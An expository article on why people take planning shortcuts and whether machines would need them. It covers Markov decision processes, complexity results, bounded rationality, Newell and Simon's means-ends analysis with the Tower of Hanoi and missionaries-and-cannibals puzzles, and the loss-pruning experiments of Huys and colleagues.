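# Human planning shortcuts and whether machines should be expected to share them

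## Why exact planning is out of reach and what counts as a shortcut

Planning is choosing a course of action by working out beforehand where it would lead. A traveller who compares two train connections is planning, and so is a chess player who considers a sacrifice. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists describe it in much the same way, as a search through possible sequences of actions for the one with the best expected result. People rarely carry out that search in full. They look a few steps ahead and stop, reject a plan that begins with a heavy loss, aim for an intermediate goal, or repeat a sequence that worked before.

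Why they do so is less settled. The reasons may include the size of the problems, which can be too large for any planner to solve exactly, and difficulties specific to people, such as the effort of holding a half-finished plan in memory. If a shortcut comes from the size of the problem, programs should need something like it too, but a shortcut that comes from the limits of human memory may have no counterpart in a computer.

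### States, actions and the value of a plan

A planning problem is usually formalized as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, transition probabilities, and rewards. The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the rewards are numbers that measure how good each transition is. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next, so the planner can ignore how it got there. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Expected-utility maximization here means choosing the course of action with the highest total value when each outcome is weighted by its probability.

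Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, give a toy example. Someone wants a sand castle and can either dig a moat or build the castle. Digging works half the time. Building the castle works with probability 1/4 if there is no moat and 1/2 if there is one, and a failed attempt destroys the moat half the time. If a finished castle is worth 1 and everything else 0, the value of a plan is its chance of producing a castle.

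With one action left, the builder should build, and the position is worth 1/4 without a moat and 1/2 with one. Now suppose two actions are left and there is no moat. Digging first leads with equal chances to a position worth 1/2 or one worth 1/4, which averages 3/8. Building at once is better, because it succeeds with probability 1/4 and otherwise leaves a second attempt worth 1/4, for a total of 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16.

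That calculation started from the end and worked backwards, and the equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman generalizes it. Write V(s, h) for the value of state s when h actions remain:

V(s, h) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + V(s′, h − 1) ], with V(s, 0) = 0

In words, a state is worth as much as the best action available in it, and an action is worth its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it might lead to, weighted by their probability. When the process has no fixed end, a discount factor between 0 and 1 multiplies the value of the next state, so distant rewards count for less. A planner that computes V exactly and always takes the maximizing action does as well in expectation as any planner can.

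### How the tree grows

The direct way to find the best sequence of actions is to examine every possible sequence. Together the sequences form a decision tree, with the current state at the root, a branch for each action and a node for each future state. Node expansion means working out the value and successors of a state, and planning depth is the number of steps ahead the planner considers.

Choosing between two options at each of eight steps gives 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences and 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 510 future states. Considering each state for one second would take eight and a half minutes. In a game with about 30 legal moves per position, looking six plies ahead (a ply is a single move by one player) gives 30⁶ = 729 million sequences. A person who spent one second on each would need 23 years. A program that handles a million sequences a second would need twelve minutes, but looking two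 plies further would multiply the work by 900 and take it more than a week. *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources in Human Planning* (Callaway et al., 2022) calls a full traversal of the tree of future states infeasible because of this exponential growth.

The tree can exaggerate the difficulty, though, because different branches often reach the same state. Suppose someone takes 20 steps through a building of six rooms with two doors each. There are over a million possible routes, but Bellman's equation needs only one small sum for each combination of room, door and number of steps remaining, or 6 × 2 × 20 = 240 sums. This method, dynamic programming, avoids almost all of the work and still finds the best choice. The human habits listed above, by contrast, each leave something unexamined and so risk a worse decision. Here, "shortcut" will mean only a saving that carries this risk.

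### What the complexity results prove

Complexity theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the work needed to solve it grows with the length of its description. A problem counts as tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of that length.

An MDP written out state by state, with every transition probability in a table, is tractable in this sense. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, took that as known for the three standard versions of the problem and showed that all three are P-complete. This means they are among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, and dividing the work among many processors probably would not speed it up dramatically. The partially observed version, in which part of the state is hidden from the planner, is PSPACE-complete, which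 means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis add that even unlimited preparation beforehand would most likely not let a planner act both quickly and optimally in the partially observed case.

The good news applies only to problems described state by state, and few are. Most are described instead by a set of facts that may be true or false (the door is locked, the key is in the drawer). Twenty such facts define more than a million states, and 50 define about 10¹⁵, so a method that is polynomial in the number of states is exponential in the length of the description. For compact descriptions of this kind, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk report from earlier work that deciding whether a good enough plan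 exists is EXP-complete in general and PSPACE-complete if the plan must end within a polynomial number of actions. EXP-completeness is the stronger result because it rules out a polynomial-time method without relying on any unproved assumption.

Planning remains hard even without chance. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, analysed STRIPS, an early planning language in which each action has preconditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it. The planner knows the starting state completely, nothing is random, and the only question is whether any plan reaches the goal. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, even when no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. With one precondition and one effect per action, the exact difficulty is still unknown. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on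 the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, describe this case as NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which no polynomial-time method is known. They ran a computer for about two weeks to establish that a shortest plan over six true-or-false facts never needs more than 39 actions.

A large tree of possible moves is, on its own, weak evidence that planning is hard. Fraenkel (2006) objects to the common explanation that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves, and offers Nim as a counterexample. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of tokens from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last token wins. A moderately large game of Nim has more possible moves than chess, yet there is a simple rule for winning it that requires no lookahead. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and makes a move that leaves an even number of ones in every column.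 With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the middle column has a single one, so the winning move is to cut the heap of 3 down to 1.

Fraenkel thinks chess is unlikely to have an undiscovered rule like that. His main evidence is that chess generalized to an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete (EXPTIME is another name for EXP). Demaine and Hearn, in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, list checkers and Go in the same class and point out that such results are among the few true lower bounds in the field, meaning that every algorithm must take exponential time on some positions.

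### What worst-case hardness leaves open

The qualifier "on some positions" matters because a hardness result concerns the worst cases in an infinite family of ever-larger problems. Ordinary chess is a single finite problem on an 8 × 8 board, so strictly speaking the theorem about n × n boards does not apply to it.

Typical cases may also be much easier than the worst ones. A well-known example is the simplex method, a standard procedure for optimization problems that can also solve MDPs. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995) report in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that it performs well in practice, although some specially built problems make it take an exponential number of steps. They add that the methods with a polynomial guarantee were so slow that people rarely used them. Bylander accepts heuristic methods, which solve most but not all instances of a problem efficiently,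 as legitimate when approximate answers are good enough.

Settling for less than the best plan can remove the difficulty. In the blocks world, a standard test problem, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks into given new stacks. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but finding some plan is trivial, because you can put every block on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up. For MDPs that run for a fixed number of steps H, Tseng (1990), in *Solving H-horizon, Stationary Markov Decision Problems in Time Proportional to Log(H)*, showed that the time to find a policy within ε of the optimum grows only with log(1/ε) and log(H), when nobody had a polynomial-time method for the exact optimum. (A horizon of a million steps takes only seven digits to write down, so a method that goes through the steps one by one takes time exponential in the length of the description.) Near-optimal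 plans are not always this easy to find, but a proof that exact planning is hard does not show that finding a decent plan is also hard.

Because exact planning is intractable, any planner that has to handle the whole range of compactly described problems, whether a brain or a computer, will sometimes run out of time or accept an inferior plan. Intractability doesn't determine which inferior plan it accepts. For example, the theorems give no reason to expect a planner to drop branches after a loss rather than stop every branch at the same depth.

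These results are also hard to use to explain human behaviour in the laboratory, because the problems there are tiny. One task that Callaway and colleagues gave their participants was a map of 17 locations with eight possible three-move routes, which a computer solves instantly. If people take shortcuts on such a problem, the reason must be that each step of thought takes time or effort, or perhaps that they bring habits suited to larger problems.

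### Earning less and choosing inconsistently

A person who plans by shortcut can depart from expected-utility maximization in two distinct ways. They can earn less than the best available plan would have earned. They can also choose in a pattern that no single utility function fits, which means that no assignment of numbers to outcomes would make every choice the option with the highest expected number. The textbook example is a cycle, in which someone takes route A over B, B over C and C over A. A utility function that fit these choices would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

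Neither departure implies the other. If the three routes differ by a penny, the cycle costs its owner next to nothing, and it is still a cycle. Conversely, a person who adds up the next two rewards and ignores everything later may lose a lot of money, while each decision, taken singly, perfectly maximizes the sum of the next two rewards. (Over a whole journey the matter is less clear, because the two rewards that count change with every move, and the person may abandon a plan that looked best one step earlier.)

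Stopping at a loss may or may not be a shortcut. Suppose one route first loses 100 points and then gains 160, while another gains 20. A planner who drops the first route on seeing the loss takes the 20 and ends up 40 points worse off. Offered a direct choice between 60 points and 20, the same person takes the 60. These two choices contradict each other if utility depends only on total points. But if a large loss is unpleasant whatever follows it, a single utility function can fit both choices, and the person may not have taken a shortcut at all. The answer depends on what the utility function is allowed to include, and choices alone may not settle it. An experiment on planning therefore has to separate a dislike of losses from a failure to consider what comes after them.

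### Rationality with limited computation

If exact planning is often impossible, it is a poor standard for judging how well someone plans. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon argued for a different standard in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He wanted to replace the all-calculating chooser of economic theory with one that has only the information and computing power of a real organism. This idea is called bounded rationality. Simon's best-known example is satisficing, which means deciding in advance what would be good enough and taking the first option that meets that threshold.

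Bounded optimality specifies the best use of limited powers, which bounded rationality in this broad sense leaves open. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed the notion for artificial agents. Under their definition, a program is bounded-optimal for a given machine and class of environments if no other program the machine could run would achieve a higher expected utility there. The standard applies to the program as a whole, so a bounded-optimal program may make individual choices that look foolish, provided that any program without those faults would do worse elsewhere or run too slowly. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) proposed that artificial intelligence could be usefully characterized as the study of bounded optimality, while granting that this claim might not stand the test of time.

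Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, brings a similar standard to psychology. The researcher specifies a task, the elementary mental operations available to a person and the cost of each operation, then works out which strategy would make the best use of them and compares it with what people do. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, score a planning strategy h in an environment e as

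RR(h, e) = E[R | h, e] − λ · E[N | h, e]

where R is the total reward from carrying out the resulting plan, N is the number of planning operations the strategy performs, λ is the cost of one operation, and E stands for the expected value. The resource-rational strategy is the one with the highest score.

Which strategy is better depends on λ. In an invented example, expanding all 510 future states in the tree leads to an average reward of 60 points, while a shortcut that expands only 20 earns 50. If each expansion deducts 0.01 points, the exhaustive search scores 60 − 5.1 = 54.9 and the shortcut 50 − 0.2 = 49.8, so the exhaustive search is better. If each expansion deducts 0.1 points, the scores are 9 and 48, and the shortcut is better. A machine and a person facing the same tree could therefore differ in what they ought to do simply because the deduction for each expansion is smaller for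 one of them.

According to Callaway and colleagues, psychologists had mostly proposed shortcuts one at a time and tested each against behaviour. That procedure can find only shortcuts somebody has thought of. It also gives no general way to predict which shortcut a person will use in a new situation, or how severe a loss will make them abandon a branch, and it doesn't formally explain why people use shortcuts. Deriving the best strategy from the task and the costs of computation addresses these problems, but only if the researcher starts with the right operations and costs. The derivation also takes a lot of computation. Choosing which computations to perform is itself a sequential decision problem, called a metalevel MDP, and according to Consul and colleagues the exact value of a computation is generally intractable to calculate.

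## Means-ends analysis in Newell and Simon's problem solvers

Some of the earliest detailed models of human planning shortcuts were computer programs. In the mid-1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who also argued for bounded rationality, began writing programs to solve problems that people find difficult and comparing the programs' steps with people's. Their best-known procedure, means-ends analysis, looks for the biggest difference between the current situation and the goal, then an action that would reduce it. This avoids most of the search through the decision tree but leads people into a particular mistake.

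### The Logic Theorist

*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) describes the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. It had a store of axioms and previously proved theorems, and it mostly worked backwards from the expression it had to prove. If the target was B and the store contained "A implies B", the new problem was to prove A. If the target was "A implies C" and the store contained "A implies B", the program only had to prove "B implies C". To prove "p implies p", for example, it found the theorem "p implies (p or p)". It then had to prove "(p or p) implies p", which was an axiom.

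Newell and his colleagues gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems from chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. It proved 38, about half of those in less than a minute each. The researchers estimated that their main exhaustive method would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the program proved in minutes. Much of the time saved came from a similarity test, which picked out about a tenth of the stored theorems as worth trying for a proof by substitution.

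Because the program searched selectively, it had no guarantee of finding a proof. Extra knowledge could also slow it down. One theorem took about 45 minutes when the store held all the earlier theorems, because they led to so many dead ends, and only 15 minutes when the store held just the axioms and one earlier theorem.

Newell and colleagues pointed out that hints helped the program, as they help people. It could not prove Theorem 2.12 from the axioms alone, but it found a three-step proof once they added a single earlier theorem to the store. This is weak evidence that people solve problems the same way, because almost any program that builds on stored results would benefit from a useful one. Newell and colleagues also had not fitted the program to human data. In *Human Problem Solving*, a 1971 article based on the last chapter of their 1972 book of the same name, Simon and Newell conceded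 that the claim to have explained the human process had rested on "slender evidence".

### The General Problem Solver

The successor program was more general. Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, presented the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which kept the solving procedure separate from the facts about each task. A researcher described the possible states, the actions (called operators) and the kinds of difference that each operator could reduce. GPS then applied means-ends analysis:

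1. Compare the current state with the goal, and stop if there is no difference.
2. Pick the largest difference.
3. Find an operator that reduces it.
4. If the operator's preconditions hold, apply it and go back to step 1.
5. If a precondition does not hold, make it a subgoal, run the same procedure on that subgoal, and then return to the operator.

"Largest" presupposes a ranking of differences, which the researcher also supplied. The quality of the solution depends heavily on that ranking.

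The Tower of Hanoi shows the procedure at its best. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the left one, with the largest at the bottom. The task is to move the stack to the right peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. The natural ranking puts larger disks first.

With three disks, the largest difference is that the large disk is on the wrong peg. It can move to the right peg only if nothing lies on top of it and the right peg is empty, so both smaller disks have to go to the middle. The medium disk comes first, but the small one is on top of it. The small disk must also stay off the middle peg, where the medium disk is going, so it has to go to the right. That move is legal immediately, and the rest follows:

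| Move | Purpose | Left peg | Middle peg | Right peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | large, medium, small | | |
| 1. Small disk to the right | Frees the medium disk | large, medium | | small |
| 2. Medium disk to the middle | Uncovers the large disk | large | medium | small |
| 3. Small disk to the middle | Empties the right peg | large | medium, small | |
| 4. Large disk to the right | Removes the largest difference | | medium, small | large |
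| 5. Small disk to the left | Frees the medium disk | small | medium | large |
| 6. Medium disk to the right | Removes the next difference | small | | large, medium |
| 7. Small disk to the right | Removes the last difference | | | large, medium, small |

No position offers more than three legal moves, so there are at most 3⁷ = 2,187 sequences of seven moves. Means-ends analysis finds the shortest solution without comparing these sequences.

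The third move takes the small disk off the peg where it has to end up. A solver who only counted the disks on the right peg might refuse this move, since the count falls from one to zero. A solver using means-ends analysis makes it because moving the large disk ranks higher and requires an empty right peg.

People find the puzzle much harder than its size suggests. Four disks have only 81 possible arrangements and five have 243, yet Simon and Newell report that five disks are very difficult for most people and that larger versions are almost unsolvable until someone finds the right method. Simon and Newell estimate from thinking-aloud data that people get through only about ten states of knowledge a minute, and that short-term memory holds only a few symbols. Means-ends analysis reduces the search but adds to what the solver must remember. With five disks, the solver has to work through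 a chain of five pending moves before moving the first disk. A program can store that chain easily, while a person has to keep it in mind.

People also don't begin with the full method of nested subgoals. Goldwater's lecture notes, *Cognitive Modeling*, summarize a 1979 study by Yuichiro Anzai and Simon of one person who attempted the five-disk puzzle four times. At first she showed little sign of a strategy and followed simple rules, such as not moving the same disk twice in a row. According to Ruiz and Newell, earlier accounts of how people progress from there to the full method typically assumed that people already had means-ends analysis as a general skill and used it to work out the new strategy.

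Fimbel, Lauzon and Rainville (2009), in *Performance of Humans vs. Exploration Algorithms on the Tower of London Test*, saw signs of a similar change in a related puzzle with three balls on three pegs. Thirty young adults solved problems that needed two to eight moves. Up to five moves, their times grew exponentially, like those of a program that searches systematically with little memory. From five to eight moves, their times did not increase significantly, while the program's kept growing. The researchers concluded that people had started by exploring and then picked up better strategies. But everyone got the problems in order of increasing length, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of practice and length.

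### Thinking aloud

Newell and Simon asked people to say aloud whatever went through their minds as they solved problems, because solution times and final answers do not show which subgoals a person pursued. They divided the transcript, called a protocol, into short phrases and worked out what the person knew at each point and which operation led from one point to the next. They could then compare this sequence with a program's trace, a printed record of the subproblems it had worked on and the methods it had tried.

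One of Newell and Simon's problems was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. The nine remaining letters allow 362,880 assignments. At five a minute, trying them all would take about 50 days, but many people finish within ten minutes. They start with the columns where they already know the most. The rightmost column is 5 + 5, so T is 0 with 1 to carry, and similar deductions settle six of the nine letters without guessing.

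People filled in the letters in roughly the order that this method predicts. This is good evidence that they used the method, but weak evidence about the mechanisms behind it, because any solver using the method would have to follow much the same order. Simon and Newell argued more generally that the better someone adapts to a task, the more their behaviour reflects the task, and that their own limits show only when the task strains them. They saw one such limit in how people, including chess players, follow one line of moves and then return to the starting position. A program with enough memory can keep a list of promising positions and switch between them, which Simon and Newell thought more efficient.

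The protocols also showed where the programs differed from people. People proving theorems in logic often ignored some details of an expression and planned in simplified terms. Versions of GPS could do this too, but they kept the simplified problem strictly separate from the original, whereas people moved freely between the two. Means-ends analysis was prominent in theorem proving and less so in some other tasks. By 1971 Simon and Newell regarded it as a special case of using any available information to judge which position to continue from and which operator to try. They also acknowledged the complaint that they had tested the theory in detail on only three kinds of task (chess, logic and letter arithmetic), and that it explained what people did only after someone had specified how those people represented the problem.

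A more basic objection is that people may not be able to report how they think. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case for this in 1977. In one of their studies, shoppers choosing the best of four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. Talking might also change the thinking it is supposed to reveal.

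Anders Ericsson and Simon replied in 1980 that the reliability of a report depends on what the experimenter asks for. They argued that people who only say aloud the words already in their minds think much as they would in silence. Putting an image into words slows them down, and explaining their reasons takes extra thought that can change what they do next. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came largely from requests for reasons. Newell and colleagues had already made a similar distinction in 1958 between thinking aloud, which they treated as a piece of behaviour like circling an answer on a test, and theorizing about one's own mind.

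This reply deals better with distortion than with omission. Ericsson and Simon accepted that transcripts will omit steps so practised that they no longer pass through short-term memory. A transcript can therefore show that someone took up a subgoal without showing why it came to mind.

Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, writes that the approach dominated research on problem solving for more than three decades, until the field declined in the early 1990s and researchers stopped inferring strategies from protocols. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, still considered means-ends analysis a good general description of human thought, but added that the theory needed a notion of strength, so that some rules could take precedence over others, to explain why people vary and why they improve with practice.

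### Missionaries and cannibals

River-crossing puzzles test means-ends analysis without relying on what people say, because the experimenter can record every move. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. Someone must row the boat each way, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank that has any missionaries. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings.

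After each crossing in that solution, the number of travellers on the far bank is 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 2, 4, 3, 5, 4 and 6. Before the sixth crossing, two missionaries and two cannibals are across, and one of each has to row back, whereas every other return trip takes only one person. Experimenters in the 1970s, including John Thomas and James Greeno, found that people had particular trouble with the sixth crossing.

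Schmalhofer and Polson (1986), in *A production system model for human problem solving*, gave the puzzle to 40 students. On average, the students made 16.55 legal moves, about five and a half more than necessary, and tried another 3.73 illegal ones, so nearly one attempt in five broke the rules. These averages cover the whole puzzle and do not isolate the sixth crossing.

Jeffries, Polson and colleagues, in *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems* (1977), compared four versions of the puzzle that differed only in their cover story. The story did not affect the number of legal moves, but it greatly affected the number of illegal ones. This suggests that the detours come from the structure of the puzzle, while the story affects how easily people notice that a move is forbidden. To explain both results, the researchers proposed a model that combined means-ends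 rules for judging moves, a memory for positions already visited, and an imperfect check for illegal moves. Simon and Reed (1976), in *Modeling strategy shifts in a problem-solving task*, fitted a different simulation to explain how performance changed when people received a hint or solved the puzzle a second time.

Schmalhofer and Polson objected that the model of Jeffries and colleagues needed contrived additions to handle a larger puzzle, with five of each traveller and a boat for three. In the model, people run through the possible moves in a fixed order and evaluate each one. If people do this, a screen that lists every possible move and its result should make the puzzle easier. Schmalhofer and Polson showed such lists to 80 students working on the larger puzzle and no list to another 40. The groups needed almost the same number of legal moves (27.85 and 27.88 with the two lists, 27.10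 without) and took equally long over them. The researchers concluded that the students had ignored the lists and did not normally work out where a move would lead before making it.

Their own model proposes moves in two ways. One keeps the numbers of missionaries and cannibals equal, and the other sends many travellers over and few back. The model then screens the proposals, sometimes with a means-ends test that rejects any return trip with a full boat. Using the same parameters for all three puzzles they studied, it predicted 17.34 legal moves on the standard puzzle, close to the observed 16.55. It was less accurate on illegal moves, predicting 2.86 when the students made 3.73, and it understated how much the students differed from one another.

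### Why the shortcut fails at the sixth crossing

The means-ends test works almost everywhere in this puzzle. On four of the five return trips in the shortest solution, sending back a full boat would undo the previous crossing, and the test correctly rejects that move. On the sixth crossing, however, a single traveller cannot go back without leaving the missionaries outnumbered on one of the banks. The only legal choices are to send back the two missionaries who have just arrived or one missionary and one cannibal. The mixed pair is the right choice, but the test rejects both because each takes two people away from the goal. A solver who insists on sending back only one person will attempt an illegal move.

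The error occurs because the method saves effort by evaluating a move by its immediate effect on the difference from the goal, without exploring later consequences. A necessary retreat therefore looks the same as a pointless one. In the Tower of Hanoi, ranking the disks solves this problem by making each retreat a step towards a more important subgoal. Schmalhofer and Polson note that no comparable analysis is readily available for river-crossing puzzles.

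Schmalhofer and Polson also measured how much such rules help by removing both the means-ends test and a rule that keeps the missionaries on the far bank once all of them have arrived. The average simulated solution grew from 17.34 moves to 26.04 on the standard puzzle and from 27.37 to 36.78 on the five-and-five puzzle, but hardly changed on a puzzle with four of each. Because they removed both rules at once, the test's own share of the benefit is unknown. Still, the two rules together shortened solutions to the standard puzzle by almost nine moves, even though the means-ends test obstructs the sixth crossing.

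Looking a little further ahead would also get a solver past the obstacle. The number of people on the far bank doesn't rise above four until the ninth crossing, so a solver choosing the sixth has to look four crossings ahead to see any gain. Most positions have only two legal moves, so there are about sixteen sequences to check. A computer can do this easily, but a person has to keep track of who is on which bank through four imagined crossings for each sequence, and most of the sequences bring no progress.

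## Stopping at a large loss: the pruning experiments

People who get stuck at the sixth crossing reject a move because its immediate result looks bad, so they never reach the progress that follows it. A loss of money can have the same effect. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested whether people planning several moves ahead stop following a branch of the decision tree once it reaches a large loss. Dropping a branch without evaluating what lies beyond it is called pruning. Pruning at a loss is risky because a larger gain may follow. Some search algorithms avoid this risk by dropping only branches that are certain to be worse than one they have already examined.

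### Six boxes and three sizes of loss

The 46 volunteers, recruited at University College London, saw six boxes on a screen. Each box had two keys, each leading to a different box, and the layout never changed. Participants first practised until they could reach a target box, up to four moves away, on nine attempts out of ten. The experimenters then gave each move a fixed payoff, which was a gain of 140 or 20 pence, a loss of 20 pence, or a large loss. Plus and minus signs under each box reminded participants of the payoffs available there.

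In each round, the computer placed the participant in a random box and told them how many moves to make, from two to eight. The aim was to earn as much as possible over the whole sequence. In half the rounds, participants had to enter their last two to four moves all at once, without seeing the results in between, so they had to plan those moves in advance. Everyone played 48 rounds, and the researchers treated the first 24 as practice.

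A computer can easily search even the longest rounds, which have 256 possible sequences. But pruning saves a lot of work for a person tracing sequences mentally. A tree of three moves contains 14 future states, and ignoring everything beyond a large loss on the first move leaves eight.

The large loss was 70 pence for 15 participants, 100 for 16 and 140 for the other 15. Nothing else differed between the groups. With a loss of 140, there was always an equally good sequence that avoided it, so pruning cost nothing. With a loss of 100, pruning sometimes cost money, and with a loss of 70 it cost the most, because the gain of 140 more than made up for the loss.

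In one three-move problem, the 140 group had two equally good sequences, each ending 20 pence down. One went through the large loss and the equally large gain, but people reliably chose the other, which avoided both. For the 70 group, the sequence through the loss earned 50 pence, and people were willing to take it. But when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move round, they tended to avoid the loss and so missed the gain.

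### From full lookahead to pruning

People might avoid a path through a loss for several reasons, so Huys and colleagues fitted a series of increasingly complex models to the choices. They scored each model on how well it fit, with a penalty for extra parameters.

The first model assumed full lookahead. It computed the exact value of each option and allowed for random errors, which were less likely when the options differed more in value. In 77% of choices, people picked the option that the model valued more highly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People were evidently planning to some extent, even in the longer rounds.

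The second model added a general tendency to stop. At every step, the search ended with a fixed probability γ, and everything beyond that point counted as zero. On average, this gave the payoff of the second move a weight of 1 − γ, that of the third (1 − γ)², and so on. The change improved the score, and the model also did far better than a model-free alternative, in which people choose by values learned from past reward without simulating consequences.

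The third model tested the pruning hypothesis by using two stopping probabilities, γ_S after a large loss and γ_G after any other payoff. Because chance plays no part in where a move leads, Bellman's equation becomes

V(s, h) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + (1 − γ) · V(s′, h − 1) ]

where γ is γ_S if the move brings the large loss and γ_G otherwise.

To see what this does to a decision, suppose someone with two moves left can either lose 70 and then gain 140, or gain 20 twice. For simplicity, let the search stop only after large losses, with probability g. The first path then appears to be worth

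−70 + 140(1 − g) = 70 − 140g

while the second is worth 40. The person wrongly prefers the second path once g exceeds 30/140, or about 0.21. If g is 0.6, the first path appears to be worth −14, and the person gives up 30 pence by rejecting it. With a loss of 100, the two paths would really be worth the same. With a loss of 140, the second would really be better.

Separating the two probabilities helped explain people's choices clearly better. In the final model, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after large losses than elsewhere for 40 of the 46 participants.

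One pattern remained unexplained. From one of the boxes, a move that lost 20 pence made the 140-pence gain reachable, while the alternative gained 20. With at least two moves left, people correctly took the small loss about 90% of the time. With only one move left, the large gain was out of reach, yet people still took the loss about 40% of the time. The fourth model therefore added a learned attraction to boxes that had led to rewards and a learned aversion to those that had led to losses. It predicted 91% of choices and had the best score of all the models. The models' percentages measure how well they fit the same choices the researchers used to set their parameters, so they probably overstate how well the models would predict new choices.

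The equation also limits what the fit can prove. Huys and colleagues used it because averaging over every possible way of cutting the tree would have taken too much computation, and they point out that the version with a single stopping probability is the exact solution to a different planning problem. The version with two is also an exact solution, for a game that may end after any move and is more likely to end after a large loss. Participants knew exactly how many moves they had, so they had no reason to think they were playing such a game. Still, we can't tell from their choices alone whether they stopped thinking at the loss or thought further and gave the later gain too little weight.

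### Short lookahead and loss aversion

A general failure to look ahead would also make people miss gains that follow a loss, but they would miss them as often after small losses as after large ones. People usually accepted a loss of 20 to reach the gain of 140, so they could look past a small loss. The third model's improvement over the second is the formal version of this argument.

Loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, is harder to rule out. In the worked example, someone who considers both payoffs but weights losses 1.43 times as heavily as gains would value the first path at −100 + 140 = 40. With any heavier weighting they would reject it, as a person who prunes would, so no single choice of this kind can distinguish loss aversion from pruning.

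Pruning and loss aversion make different predictions when the later payoffs change. If the gain behind the loss grows by 100 pence, the path becomes 100 pence more attractive to a loss-averse planner but only 40 pence more attractive to one who stops at the loss with probability 0.6. If the loss comes on the last move, pruning has no effect because there is nothing beyond it to ignore, while loss aversion still applies in full.

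Huys and colleagues therefore fitted models in which each of the four payoffs could have any weight for each person. These models explained the choices poorly when they assumed full lookahead and better when they allowed for pruning. Adding free weights to the best pruning model did not improve its score. Participants weighed the large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as the large gain, but this did not account for the pruning.

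A later study with the same task raises doubts about that figure. In *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022) also found that people pruned, but the gain of 140 had about three times the weight of the loss of 140, the reverse of loss aversion. They add that the healthy volunteers of 2012 had not shown typical loss aversion either, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper's ratio of 1.4. The estimated weights also depended on whether the model included pruning, and Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not cleanly separate pruning from a taste for risk. Both studies support a specific effect of large losses on planning, but how much people dislike the losses themselves remains uncertain.

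### Reflex or calculation

Huys and colleagues call this kind of pruning Pavlovian, meaning that the loss triggers it automatically, whatever the consequences. They compare it to the behavior of pigeons that have learned that a light predicts food and keep pecking at the light even when every peck cancels the food. A person who prunes by reflex should keep doing so when it costs money, while a person who has worked out that pruning is worthwhile should do it less as it becomes more expensive.

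Participants apparently pruned to the same extent in all three groups, although pruning reduced income most in the 70 group and not at all in the 140 group. When the best sequence included a large loss, the 140 group avoided that sequence much more than the other groups did. This could suggest that participants calculated when to prune, but a model with the same stopping probabilities in every group reproduced the difference, because a later gain can outweigh a loss of 70 more easily than a loss of 140. Fitting each group separately did not improve the model's score.

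People also accepted large losses more readily early in a sequence than later. In rounds of four or five moves, they were more likely to find the best sequence if its large loss came in the first half. This could mean that they pruned only when the tree became too large to handle, which would be a sensible use of limited effort. But Huys and colleagues showed that fixed stopping probabilities can produce the same pattern with the payoffs in this task, though not with every set of payoffs.

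The comparison between groups is the best evidence for a reflex, but with about 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference in pruning. Each person also took part in only one session of an hour and a half, which may be too short to unlearn a habit. If large losses in everyday life seldom lead to larger gains, stopping at them could be a good general policy that people brought into the laboratory. Pruning could then be automatic within the task and still be a reasonable adaptation to life outside it.

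Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, developed the alternative view, in which the planner weighs the benefit of each further step of thought against its cost. Their algorithm estimates the value of a branch from the rewards it has simulated so far plus a learned value for the state where the simulation ended, which serves as a heuristic value function. It expands the branch only if the expected improvement in the final choice exceeds the cost of the time. For a branch that currently trails the best one by d, the expected improvement is

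σ · φ(d/σ) − d · Φ(−d/σ)

Here σ measures the uncertainty about the branch's value, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions.

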